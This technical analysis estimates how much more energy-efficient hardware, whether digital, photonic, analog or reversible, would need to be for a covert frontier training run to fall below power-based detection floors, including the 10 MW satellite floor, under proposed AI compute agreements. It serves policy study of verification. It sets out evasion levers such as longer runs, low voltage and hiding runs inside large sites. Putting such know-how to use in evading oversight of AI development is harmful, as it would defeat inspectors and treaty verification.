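Figures for other models give a similar range. Epoch AI lists a power draw of 110 MW for Grok 3, which used 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and 22 MW for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which used 3.8 × 10^25. A run of Grok 4's size with the same duration and energy efficiency as Grok 3's would need 157 MW, and matching Llama's instead would take 290 MW. So 250 MW is a reasonable round number, though toward the high end, and 130 MW is worth using as a low case.

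These figures leave out the work before the final run. AI companies use many times as much computation on experiments and discarded models as on the final training, according to Epoch AI. A project that used five times the computation of its final run, spread evenly over a year, would draw about 340 MW on the same H100s. A secret developer could skip some experiments by copying published methods, but probably not all of them.

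### A run that fills one of the newest sites

Developers have probably done larger runs since Grok 4 without disclosing their size. Training computation for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Sixteen months of growth at that rate would bring a frontier run to about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026. There is no public confirmation of a run close to that size. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether any developer will reach even 10^27 FLOP before June 2027.

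The size of the newest sites puts an upper bound on the power a training run could draw. Amazon's New Carlisle data center in Indiana, which serves the AI company Anthropic, has about 1,037 MW of IT power, and Colossus 2 has 946 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). With a PUE of 1.2, New Carlisle's facility power is about 1.24 GW. A run that used the whole site would draw between 750 MW and 1 GW, at the usual 60–80% of capacity. Few runs are likely to use a whole site, because companies also divide such sites among many jobs and users.

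A one-gigawatt training run on the hardware at Colossus 2 would do roughly 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. Epoch AI credits that site with 1.11 million H100-equivalents, which works out to 0.85 kW of IT power each, or 1.2 kW at a PUE of 1.4. A gigawatt could then supply about 840,000 of them, and each might achieve 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Epoch AI also gives a figure of 1.5 million for the same site, so the computation could be a third higher. The break-even multiplier would stay the same, because it depends only on the power.

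### Break-even multipliers

| Efficiency multiplier | Grok 4, low case | Grok 4, baseline | Run that fills a new site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 MW | 250 MW | 1,000 MW |
| 3 | 43 MW | 83 MW | 333 MW |
| 10 | 13 MW | 25 MW | 100 MW |
| 30 | 4.3 MW | 8.3 MW | 33 MW |
| 100 | 1.3 MW | 2.5 MW | 10 MW |
| 1,000 | 0.13 MW | 0.25 MW | 1 MW |

With hardware 10 times as efficient, all three runs would still use more than 10 MW, the floor for satellite detection. With hardware 30 times as efficient, a developer could repeat the Grok 4 run below that floor, but a run that fills a new site would need hardware 100 times as efficient to stay below it.

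The multiplier depends on the detection floor as much as on the run. That floor is probably above 10 MW for an outsider searching a whole country. Epoch AI generally includes American sites in its database only if they will reach roughly 100 MW of IT power. The size thresholds for grid studies in Texas and energy reporting in the European Union also work like detection floors, at least for a developer who obeys the law.

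| Floor | Grok 4, low case | Grok 4, baseline | Run that fills a new site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW, Epoch AI's database | 1.3 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 75 MW, grid studies in Texas | 1.7 | 3.3 | 13 |
| 10 MW, satellite test | 13 | 25 | 100 |
| 0.5 MW, energy reporting in the EU | 260 | 500 | 2,000 |

The first and last rows are slightly too high, because Epoch AI and the European Union count IT power rather than facility power.

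Digital chips already in use provide part of the required gain. An H100 needs about 1.42 kW of IT power by Epoch AI's factors (700 watts × 2.03), while the Stargate site in Abilene needs 0.81 kW per H100-equivalent. The chips in Abilene are therefore about 1.75 times as efficient as H100s, so a new processor would have to be 14 times as efficient as they are, rather than 25 times. If digital chips reach the fivefold gain over H100s that Epoch AI projects for Google's fifth building in Omaha, a photonic or analog processor in 2028 would have to be only five times as efficient as its digital competitors to hide a run of Grok 4's size.

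Stating the requirement as energy per FLOP can be clearer, because the baseline keeps changing. A site that draws 10 MW for 100 days uses 8.64 × 10^13 joules. To do 5 × 10^26 FLOP with that energy, the site can use at most 0.17 picojoules per FLOP, including cooling and all other overheads. For 3 × 10^27 FLOP, the limit is about 0.03 picojoules. These limits don't depend on assumptions about H100s, so they are also better to compare with an engineer's claims for a new processor.

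### Training for longer

A developer can also reduce power by training for longer. This table gives the facility power for 5 × 10^26 FLOP on H100s:

| Duration | 25% utilization | 35% utilization | 50% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 days | 700 MW | 500 MW | 350 MW |
| 100 days | 350 MW | 250 MW | 175 MW |
| 270 days | 130 MW | 93 MW | 65 MW |

Dividing the power requirements by 10 MW gives break-even multipliers from 70 down to 6.5. A developer who can train slowly and uses the chips well would need a much smaller efficiency gain from new hardware than one in a hurry. At 35% utilization and with no new hardware, the run would have to last 2,500 days, or nearly seven years, to stay within 10 MW.

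Commercial developers have a reason not to wait that long. Epoch AI found that training times for frontier language models have grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, but estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't pay. Better chips and methods keep arriving, so a developer who starts later can get more out of each day of training. Suppose a run lasts L years and has to end on a fixed date, and each year's delay in starting multiplies the value of a day's training by G. The total value of the run is then proportional to:

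L × G^(−L), which is largest when L = 1 ÷ ln G

Epoch AI estimates that each year algorithms improve threefold and chip performance per dollar improves by a factor of 1.35. Multiplying these gives a G of about 4, so the best length for a training run is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This matches Epoch AI's median estimate, which has a 90% confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

An international agreement could weaken this reason to hurry. If it stopped progress in algorithms but chips kept improving at the same rate, G would fall to 1.35 and the best length would rise to 3.3 years. Over that time, a run of Grok 4's size would need only 21 MW on ordinary H100s, and hardware twice as efficient would cut that to about the satellite floor. The longer run would give inspectors more time to find the site, and the developer would have to keep it running and the staff quiet throughout. Even so,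 a nine-month limit based on commercial competition is a poor guide to what a secret project would do.

### Limits in proposed agreements

The table uses the same baseline assumptions to show the power needed to break the limits listed in *How to Catch a GPU*. For limits on total FLOP, it assumes a 100-day run at 35% utilization. For limits on FLOP/s, it assumes that these apply to the chips' peak 16-bit speed.

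| Limit | Rule above the limit | H100s | Facility power | Break-even multiplier at 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | Two proposals ban it | 334,000 | 500 MW | 50 |
| 10^25 FLOP | One bans it, two require a license | 3,300 | 5 MW | Already below |
| 10^24 FLOP | One bans it | 330 | 0.5 MW | Already below |
| 10^22 FLOP | One requires monitoring | 3 | 5 kW | Already below |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | One bans it | 100,000 | 150 MW | 15 |
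| 10^18 FLOP/s | One requires a license | 1,000 | 1.5 MW | Already below |

Past training runs fit these figures fairly well. Epoch AI lists 6.7 MW for Inflection-2, a 2023 model trained with 10^25 FLOP, and 1.1 MW for Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a 2021 model trained with 10^24 FLOP. The strictest proposal also bans using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. Thirty-three H100s using 50 kW could do that much computation in 100 days, and 3,300 could do it in one day.

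H100s drawing 10 MW for 100 days can perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP, almost exactly the estimated 2.1 × 10^25 that OpenAI used to train GPT-4. That training run drew about 19 MW on older chips, so ordinary hardware progress has already reduced the power needed for a run of this size to about 10 MW, which is the satellite floor.

Runs this small also fit easily inside large, publicly known sites. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates that the largest data center at the time could do more than 20 such runs each month. He expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be capable of over 225 a month by the end of 2027. Inspectors could find a banned run at such a site only by checking what the machines are doing.

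The 10^27 limit looks much easier to enforce, since breaking it in 100 days takes 500 MW on H100s. But a fixed limit becomes less useful as algorithms improve, because developers can build equally capable models with less computation. *How to Catch a GPU* therefore expects thresholds to fall over time. If Epoch AI's threefold yearly improvement continued, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train now would take 2 × 10^25 in about three and a half years, and a developer could train it in 100 days on 10 MW of H100s. An agreement that restricted research would presumably slow this improvement, though nobody knows by how much.

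### When only part of the machine improves

A large saving on arithmetic alone can be a much smaller one for the whole system. Suppose a share f of the system's energy goes to the part that improves, and that part becomes g times as efficient. The unchanged part still uses 1 − f of the original energy and the improved part uses f/g, so:

gain of the whole system = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/g)

Computer engineers use the same formula, known as Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. Even if the improved part used no energy, the gain could not exceed 1 ÷ (1 − f), so a 25-fold gain requires f to be at least 96%, and a 100-fold gain at least 99%.

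In current data centers, the GPUs' share is far below that. Epoch AI estimated it at 41%, based on specifications for Nvidia's GB200 systems at peak operation. For each watt that the GPUs use, the rest of the server uses another 0.53 watts. Networking and management equipment multiplies the total by 1.14, and cooling and power losses multiply it by 1.4, so the facility uses 2.44 watts in all.

If a developer replaced the GPUs with processors that used no energy and changed nothing else, the site's power use would fall by a factor of only 1.7. This slightly understates the reduction, because the site would also need less cooling. GPUs use 57% of IT power, so if cooling and power losses shrank in proportion to IT power, the factor would be 2.3. The 250 MW run would still need 107 MW.

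| Share of energy that improves | That part 10 times as efficient | That part 100 times as efficient | That part uses no energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 96% | 7.4 | 20 | 25 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The shares could change if each new processor did the work of many GPUs, because the site might then need fewer servers and less networking, which would make f larger. But to get from 107 MW to 10 MW, the developer would have to cut the energy of everything around the processors by a factor of nearly 11. Multiplying numbers with less energy wouldn't achieve that cut by itself, because the machine would still have to store the model, read the training data and exchange results between processors.

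### A fixed run and a moving frontier

How long a gain in efficiency keeps training hidden depends on whether the developer wants to repeat a particular run or keep up with the frontier. A fixed run gets easier to hide over time. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year, which would make it 25 times as efficient in about nine and a half years without any new kind of processor. Keeping up with the frontier gets harder to hide, because the power of the largest runs has been doubling every year. If that continued with the new hardware, a 25-fold gain would cut the 250 MW run to 10 MW, but frontier runs would rise above the satellite floor again almost immediately and return to 250 MW after about 4.6 years. Even a 100-fold gain would keep them below the floor for only two years. Epoch AI and EPRI, an American research institute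 for the electricity industry, forecast that the largest runs will draw 4 to 16 GW in 2030, which would put the break-even multiplier at 400 to 1,600. If an agreement stopped this growth, the multiplier would stop rising and the developer would need to hide only a fixed run.

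## What physics allows in energy per operation

The laws of physics allow far more than the 25-fold gain in energy efficiency that would bring a run of Grok 4's size under the satellite floor. Ordinary silicon chips could probably improve that much too, so hiding the run might not require photonic, analog or superconducting hardware. But we can't infer from physical limits how soon anyone could build chips this efficient.

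### Landauer's bound

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information has a minimum cost in heat. A circuit that resets a bit turns two possible states, 0 and 1, into a single one. That lowers the circuit's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to gain at least as much. At temperature T, they gain it by absorbing this much heat or more:

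minimum heat per erased bit = kT ln 2

At 300 K, roughly room temperature, the Landauer limit is 2.87 × 10^-21 J per bit erased, the value given in *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026). The limit on training also depends on how many bits each operation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, assumes about ten for 8-bit arithmetic, because each operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one. That allows about 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4 would take 17 megajoules, or an average of 2 watts for 100 days, which a phone charger could supply.

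Landauer's bound therefore doesn't guarantee that a large run will be visible to an inspector. It is also a poor guide to what hardware anyone will build. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes limits of this kind as "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware".

Colder hardware doesn't get around the bound. At 3 K the minimum heat is a hundred times smaller than at room temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator needs about a hundred joules of work to move one joule from 3 K to room temperature, which cancels the saving. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) uses this argument to dismiss hardware that runs at 0.015 K, and concludes that alternative hardware offers no reprieve from AI's growing energy use. That conclusion is too strong, because by the paper's own figures today's logic gates typically use 10^5 times the bound, so they could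 become far more efficient before reaching it.

### Why real circuits use far more

Part of the gap exists because circuits have to be reliable. Heat causes random fluctuations in every circuit, and the chance that one overcomes an energy barrier n times Landauer's bound is roughly 1 in 2^n. A barrier at the bound would fail about half the time. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 gigahertz, so if a tenth of them switch in each cycle, the chip performs more than 10^24 switches a day. To keep errors to about one a day, the barrier has to be around 80 times Landauer's bound.

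A chip also spends energy charging the wires between its transistors, and a wire's capacitance per unit of length has hardly changed in decades. At today's voltage of about 0.7 V, charging the roughly 240 nanometers of wire that goes with each H100 transistor takes 24 attojoules (an attojoule is 10^-18 J), about 8,000 times Landauer's bound.

Moving data over longer distances takes even more energy. Sending one bit across a chip takes about 600 femtojoules (10^-15 J each), four times as much as a complete 16-bit operation, according to figures collected in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). CMOS is the technology used in almost all digital chips. Fetching a bit from DRAM, the main memory outside the processor, takes about 5 picojoules. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives 20 to 40 picojoules per bit, but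 those figures describe chips several generations old.

A processor uses less memory energy per operation when it reuses each number it fetches. *WMPA* defines a program's arithmetic intensity as the number of operations it performs per byte it moves. At 5 picojoules per bit, moving a byte takes 40 picojoules. A site that trained Grok 4 in 100 days on under 10 MW could use at most 0.17 picojoules per FLOP in total, so memory alone would exceed that limit unless each byte moved was used in at least 235 operations. For a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP within the same limits, the minimum is over 1,300 operations per byte. More efficient arithmetic wouldn't lower either minimum.

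*Photons = Tokens* (2026) estimates that current AI hardware uses 10^3 to 10^6 times the thermodynamic minimum energy for one switch of one gate. The paper's gap per token (a word or part of one) is much larger, at 10^19 to 10^20 times the minimum, but a single token takes on the order of 10^12 FLOP, and better hardware would still have to do that arithmetic.

### A limit for ordinary silicon

Ho and colleagues estimate how efficient digital silicon could ever become by adding the least energy needed to switch transistors to the least needed to charge wires. They use 4-bit operations because fewer bits need less energy, which makes the limit optimistic.

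The transistor estimate multiplies two numbers:

energy per FLOP = energy per switch × number of switches

They use 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 J for the energy per switch, or about 10 to 350 times Landauer's bound. (They state the bound as 4 × 10^-21 J, which leaves out the factor of ln 2, but this hardly matters with such a wide range.) They base the number of switches per operation on a published design for a 4-bit multiplier that needs about 300 transistors. Only a tenth of the transistors in a typical circuit switch at a time, which gives 30 switches, but control circuits could raise the number to 3,000. These figures put the limit between 3.3 × 10^14 and 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP per joule.

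The wire estimate is:

energy per FLOP = capacitance per meter × wire length × number of wires × voltage²

The paper's most optimistic case combines a tenth of today's capacitance, 12.5-nanometer wires and a 0.1 V supply. Multiplying the ranges gives 2.4 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. The paper's summary table gives an upper end ten times lower, apparently by mistake, since the text elsewhere uses 10^19.

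To combine the two, Ho and colleagues drew random values from all these ranges many times and added the energies. The geometric mean is 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit FLOP per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way. They also assume that the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy and the limit falls to 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule. An H100 reaches 1.4 × 10^12 at its peak, about 207 times less. Their summary gives a range of 50 to 1,000 for this gap and describes the work as a first pass.

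The estimate is most likely to be misleading about memory. It uses the lengths of wires inside the arithmetic unit, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that fetching data from outside the chip involves longer ones. The 207-fold headroom applies to arithmetic, so a complete training system would have less unless memory and networking improved as much.

### Headroom over the chips of 2026

Rubin, NVIDIA's newest GPU, performs 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, 17.5 × 10^15 in 8-bit and 35 × 10^15 in 4-bit. The advertised 50 × 10^15 applies only when the chip can skip many of the calculations. NVIDIA's datasheet uses 1.8 kW per GPU in one comparison, while *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* (Tom's Hardware) reports a final rating of 2.3 kW. The table compares Rubin with the silicon limit at the same precision, using the square rule to convert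 the limit.

| Precision | Silicon limit, FLOP per joule | Rubin at 1.8 kW | Rubin at 2.3 kW | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.9 × 10^14 | 2.2 × 10^12 | 1.7 × 10^12 | 130–170 |
| 8-bit | 1.2 × 10^15 | 9.7 × 10^12 | 7.6 × 10^12 | 120–150 |
| 4-bit | 4.7 × 10^15 | 1.9 × 10^13 | 1.5 × 10^13 | 240–310 |

Comparing the 4-bit limit with Rubin's 16-bit speed would give a headroom of over 2,000, which is 16 times too high. The factor-of-five uncertainty applies to every row.

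So digital chips could in principle pass the 25-fold break-even for a run of Grok 4's size. If Ho and colleagues' distribution is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, it implies about a 90% chance that the limit is more than 25 times the H100's efficiency. At the central estimate of the 8-bit limit, the arithmetic for that run would need only about 50 kW over 100 days. The rest of the machine would need more power, but the physics of silicon does not force such a run to use more than 10 MW.

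*Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) argues that future AI work must move to a new kind of processor, "Beyond-Digital-CMOS" hardware, that uses roughly 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation. The silicon limit is 3.4 femtojoules at 16 bits and 0.85 at 8 bits, so ordinary chips might also reach that range.

### How long digital chips would need

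The forecast that digital chips could become 25 times as efficient in nine and a half years assumes that their efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) derives that rate from the leading chips' speed in 16-bit arithmetic. An earlier Epoch AI study found that the efficiency of machine-learning GPUs doubled only every 3.0 years. At that rate, the same gain would take 14 years.

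Recent chips complicate both figures. The H100 went on sale in late 2022, and four years of 40% annual improvement would have made its successors 3.8 times as efficient. Rubin is only 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, but 2.7 to 3.4 times as efficient in 8-bit. Much of the recent progress has come from lower-precision arithmetic, and that can't continue for long because there are few bits left to remove. The best chip in Epoch AI's 2024 comparison, Meta's MTIA, reaches up to 2.1 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, which is slightly less than Rubin's 16-bit efficiency at 1.8 kW but more than its 16-bit efficiency at 2.3 kW.

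But a developer who can train in 8-bit arithmetic can already get most of this gain. At 35% utilization, a run of Grok 4's size would need about 9,400 Rubin GPUs for 100 days. NVIDIA fits 40,000 of them into a 100 MW site, or 2.5 kW each, so the run would draw 24 MW. Using the rack power reported by Mughees and colleagues and a PUE of 1.2, it would draw 30 to 36 MW. Both figures are within a factor of four of the satellite floor, and if digital chips improve by 40% a year, the run would reach that floor in two and a half to four years. The estimate of nine and a half years is longer because it starts from an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic. Utilization might be lower on the newer chips, since faster arithmetic is harder to keep supplied with data.

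Advertised gains are a bad basis for such forecasts. NVIDIA claims that Rubin produces up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as its GB200 system. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, note that this comparison uses GB200 results with software from 2025. They found a nearly twofold gain at ordinary speeds over the newer GB300 with software from July 2026. This figure comes from early tests by the cloud company CoreWeave. They had not verified these tests, which measured running a finished model, not training one.

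The wire estimate is a bound, which may be far from what chips will achieve. In the industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite, the spacing of transistor gates shrinks only from 48 to 38 nanometers by 2037, and capacitance per meter does not fall. If wires shrink in proportion and the voltage drops from 0.7 to the roadmap's 0.6 V, charging each wire will take 1.7 times less energy. A 25-fold gain would also require other savings, mostly from switching fewer transistors and wires per operation.

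An estimated limit can also turn out too low when the technology changes. Ho and colleagues cite a 2005 estimate that the technology of the time could reach at most about 10 billion 64-bit FLOP/s per watt. Rubin reaches about 18 billion at 1.8 kW, though the estimate may well have been right for the chips of 2005.

### Precision in analog and optical arithmetic

The silicon limit doesn't apply to processors that calculate with currents or light. They have to overcome noise, and the energy this takes rises steeply with precision.

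An analog signal needs 2^B distinguishable levels to carry B bits. Each extra bit halves the gap between levels, so the noise must also be halved relative to the signal. Averaging repeated measurements reduces random noise only by the square root of their number, so each added bit takes four times as many measurements and four times as much energy. A digital circuit needs only another wire and some gates. Under the square rule, where energy grows with the square of the number of bits, going from 8 to 9 bits takes only 27% more energy.

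Garg, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Precision Analog Computing for Neural Networks*, define analog precision by asking when noise does as much damage as rounding. Rounding a signal of range R to B bits has the same effect as adding noise with a variance of R² ÷ (12 × (2^B − 1)²). Thermal noise on a capacitor and the random arrival of photons at a detector both have known variances. Setting these equal to the rounding noise gives the least energy for one result:

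energy per result = 12 × (2^B − 1)² × ε

For an electrical signal, ε is kT, or 4.1 × 10^-21 J at room temperature. For light, it is the energy of one photon, about 1.3 × 10^-19 J at the infrared wavelength common in optical fibers. Light therefore needs about 31 times as much energy for the same precision.

However, the energy is per result, and one result can be the sum of many products. If a detector adds up 1,000 products, the energy is divided among 2,000 operations (1,000 multiplications and 1,000 additions). The table gives the idealized minimums in femtojoules.

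| Precision | Thermal noise, per result | Photon noise, per result | Photon noise, per operation with 1,000 inputs | Digital silicon limit, per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 0.011 | 0.35 | 0.0002 | 0.21 |
| 8 bits | 3.2 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 12 bits | 830 | 26,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| 16 bits | 210,000 | 6,600,000 | 3,300 | 3.4 |

At 8-bit precision, optical computing could in theory use one-seventeenth as much energy per operation as the best possible digital chip. The advantage disappears between 10 and 11 bits, and at 16 bits optical computing would use about a thousand times as much energy. The optical figures exclude lasers, data converters and memory.

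Optical hardware uses less energy per multiplication when each result combines more inputs. *Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication* (2018) estimates that near-term hardware would use a few picojoules per result, counting both light and electronics. With 1,000 inputs per result, that is a few femtojoules per multiplication.

Garg and colleagues simulated how much noise a finished model can tolerate. ResNet50, an image classifier, was right 75.5% of the time without noise, 73.2% with noise equivalent to 4.8 bits, and 36.5% at 3.2 bits. Some models needed 34 times as much energy per product as others, a difference of about two and a half bits by the fourfold rule. By adjusting the precision of each layer, they reduced the energy use of an idealized optical processor running ResNet50 to 2.7 attojoules per product, with less than 2% loss of accuracy. They excluded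 optical losses, data movement and memory.

These simulations covered running a model, and training is harder. Training makes many tiny adjustments to the weights, and noise can swamp them. Some designs that Garg and colleagues describe use a digital processor for backpropagation, the step that calculates the adjustments. Digital chips can train with 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers partly because they rescale small groups of numbers to use the available levels well, and they usually keep running totals at higher precision. An analog machine would need digital circuits for that. *Prospects and applications of photonic neural networks* (2021) lists precision below 4 bits among the drawbacks of analog hardware. In *Photonic Neural Networks and Optics-informed Deep Learning Fundamentals* (2023), Tsakyridis, Moralis-Pegios and colleagues write that the field mainly aims to run trained models and isn't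 trying to replace conventional AI processors.

### Reversible computing

Landauer's bound applies only to operations that erase information. An ordinary AND gate erases information because three different input pairs all produce an output of 0. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs, so it has no minimum heat per operation. Its designers also try to recover the energy stored in wires and transistors, which an ordinary chip turns into heat each time a transistor switches.

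Recovering that energy takes time. If a circuit charges a capacitance C to a voltage V steadily over a time t, much longer than the product of its resistance R and C, the loss is:

heat = CV² × RC ÷ t

An ordinary circuit loses ½CV² when it charges. Charging it over a period of 50 times RC would cut the loss 25-fold, and slower charging would cut it further until leakage through the transistors became the main loss. But a slower circuit does less work per second, so a developer who wanted to finish on time would need many more chips. Ho and colleagues exclude such designs from their limit because they would require a substantial redesign of the hardware. There seem to be no published results from training a large model on a reversible processor.

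Ordinary chips allow a milder version of the same trade. Lowering the supply voltage from 0.7 to 0.5 V roughly halves the energy per switch, and lowering it to 0.2 V would cut the energy by a factor of 12. Ho and colleagues cite research that puts the most efficient voltage for some circuits near 0.2 V, and other research that puts the practical minimum at 0.5 V because transistors need enough current to switch. Chips run much more slowly at such low voltages, so a developer who saved power this way would have to buy more of them. Scher and Thiergart want inspectors to track those purchases.

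## Where the energy goes in photonic processors

A photonic processor can multiply numbers with very little energy, but the numbers start and end in electronic memory. In many designs, most of the energy goes into converting them to light and back. The energy advantage over a GPU therefore depends mainly on how many times the processor can use each number after converting it.

### How light multiplies a vector by a matrix

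A layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, called a vector, and multiplies it by a grid of weights, called a matrix. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose the inputs are 0.5 and 0.8, and the weights for one output are 0.6 and 0.25. A photonic processor can set two beams of light to 0.5 and 0.8 of full brightness and send them through filters that let 60% and 25% of the light through. The beams come out with brightnesses of 0.3 and 0.2, and a detector that collects both beams measures the weighted sum, 0.5. To calculate another output, the machine splits off copies of the original beams and sends them through other filters. One multiplication with its addition is called a multiply-accumulate operation, or MAC, and counts as two FLOP.

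Brightness can't be negative, but inputs and weights often are. A photonic processor that represents numbers as brightness has to split them into positive and negative parts, multiply the parts separately and combine the results. This raises hardware and energy needs two- to fourfold, according to the review *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2026).

Other designs let beams interfere, so that the phase of the light can represent a number's sign. In one such design, a mesh of interferometers, changing the weights is slow because calculating the settings for a matrix of only 12 by 12 numbers can take a processor 1.5 milliseconds. At a typical clock rate of 5 gigahertz, the mesh could do 7.5 million matrix-vector multiplications in that time.

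### One layer, step by step

The processor reads an input from memory. A digital-to-analog converter (DAC) turns it into a voltage, and a modulator uses the voltage to set the brightness of a laser beam. The light passes through the weights to a detector, which turns it into a current. An amplifier strengthens the current, and an analog-to-digital converter (ADC) turns it into a digital number. A digital circuit then applies a non-linear step, such as replacing negative results with zero, and writes the result to memory for the next layer.

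The non-linear step is why the signal returns to electronics after every layer. Without it, a stack of layers could do no more than a single matrix, and light passing through ordinary materials doesn't provide it. *Light-Bound Transformers* (Chen, Najafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which digital circuits do all the non-linear steps. MIT researchers have built a small chip that does them with light, according to MIT EECS's *Photonic processor could enable ultrafast AI computations with extreme energy efficiency*.

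The table gives the energy for one 8-bit input and one 8-bit output. Most figures come from *LightCode* (Tomich, Zhong and Englund, 2025), which simulates language models on a mix of GPUs and photonic units. The figures for the modulator, detector and amplifier come from *MDTransformer* (Serunjogi, Putra and colleagues, 2026), a simulated design whose chip is now in fabrication. *MDTransformer* lists power in watts, which the table divides by the modulators' speed, 25 billion signals a second.

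| Step | Energy |
|---|---|
| Read the input from on-chip memory | 2.4 pJ |
| DAC | 10 pJ |
| Modulator | 2 pJ |
| Detector and amplifier | 1.2 pJ |
| ADC | 3.2 pJ |
| Write the output to on-chip memory | 2.4 pJ |
| Total, without the laser | 21.2 pJ |

An H100 uses about 1.4 pJ for a complete 16-bit MAC at its peak speed. A photonic machine that converted an input, used it once and converted the result back would use 15 times as much.

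Published figures for the energy converters use vary widely. The DAC in Serunjogi and colleagues' design uses only 1.5 pJ per number. Tomich and colleagues also cite 25 to 80 femtojoules (fJ) per sample for a pair of 8-bit converters, at least 160 times less than the 13 pJ in their own simulation. But even if the converters used no energy, the other steps would take 8 pJ.

### Using each conversion many times

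In an array of N by N weights, each input contributes to N outputs and each output adds up N products. The conversion energy is therefore:

energy per FLOP = (energy per input + energy per output) ÷ (2 × N)

The last column compares the result with 0.17 pJ per FLOP, the most energy the whole site could use and still train a model of Grok 4's size in 100 days on 10 MW.

| Array | Energy per FLOP | Share of the 0.17 pJ limit |
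|---|---|---|
| 12 by 12 | 0.88 pJ | 520% |
| 64 by 64 | 0.17 pJ | 97% |
| 128 by 128 | 0.083 pJ | 49% |
| 1,000 by 1,000 | 0.011 pJ | 6% |
| 10,000 by 10,000 | 0.001 pJ | 0.6% |

The weights need conversion too. Reading an 8-bit weight from main memory, converting it and setting a modulator takes about 20 pJ, assuming Tomich and colleagues' optimistic figure of 1 pJ per bit for main memory. This energy works out to 2 fJ per MAC if the machine applies the weight to 10,000 words of text before replacing it, but the full 20 pJ per MAC if it handles a single word at a time.

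Some calculations have no fixed weights to reuse. In attention, the step in which a language model compares each word with the others, both matrices are new for every text, so the machine has to convert both. Interferometer meshes can't be updated fast enough for this, and Zhu, Ning and colleagues left them out of their simulation of attention.

Designers can also share converters. In one approach the review describes, a small capacitor next to each modulator holds its voltage, so one DAC can serve many modulators in turn. An N by N array then needs N converters for its weights instead of N².

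### Optical loss and the laser

Larger arrays use less conversion energy per operation but lose more light. Engineers measure this loss in decibels (dB), and every 10 dB cuts the light to a tenth. Serunjogi and colleagues give a loss of 0.3 dB, or about 7%, for each place where two light paths cross on the chip. Half the light is left after ten crossings, and only a thousandth after a hundred. To deliver the same amount of light, a path with a hundred crossings therefore needs a thousand times the laser power of a path with none.

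The laser's inefficiency further increases energy use. At 8-bit precision, the detector must receive at least 100 fJ of light per result to overcome photon noise. If 1% of the light gets through and the laser turns 10% of its electricity into light, the laser needs 100 pJ per result, almost five times the total in the first table. In a 128 by 128 array, that would be 0.39 pJ per FLOP, more than twice the limit for hiding the run.

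Lower precision helps a great deal. With 5-bit results, the laser would need only 1.5 pJ. Converters also use less, since the model in Zhu, Ning and colleagues doubles their power for each extra bit:

converter power = constant × 2^bits × samples per second

This doubling leads to what the review calls a precision wall. In its simulations, energy use rose so steeply with precision that using more accurate converters was not a practical way to improve a photonic processor.

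### What the machines built so far achieve

The best evidence from a complete machine comes from a photonic processor that Lightmatter, an American company, described in *Nature* in 2025. It runs unmodified neural networks for images, text and Atari games, with accuracy close to that of 32-bit digital arithmetic. According to Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer*, it performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second using 78 W of electrical power and 1.6 W of optical power, or 1.2 pJ per operation. An H100 uses 0.71 pJ per 16-bit operation at its peak, so the photonic processor is about 60% as efficient.

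The comparison depends on whether each MAC counts as one operation or two. Dumé (2025) reports in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers* that the processor has four arrays of 128 by 128 weights, or 65,536 weights in all. The processor's speed fits a clock of 1 gigahertz if a MAC counts as one operation, or 500 megahertz if it counts as two. If it counts as one, the processor would use 0.61 pJ per FLOP, slightly less than an H100.

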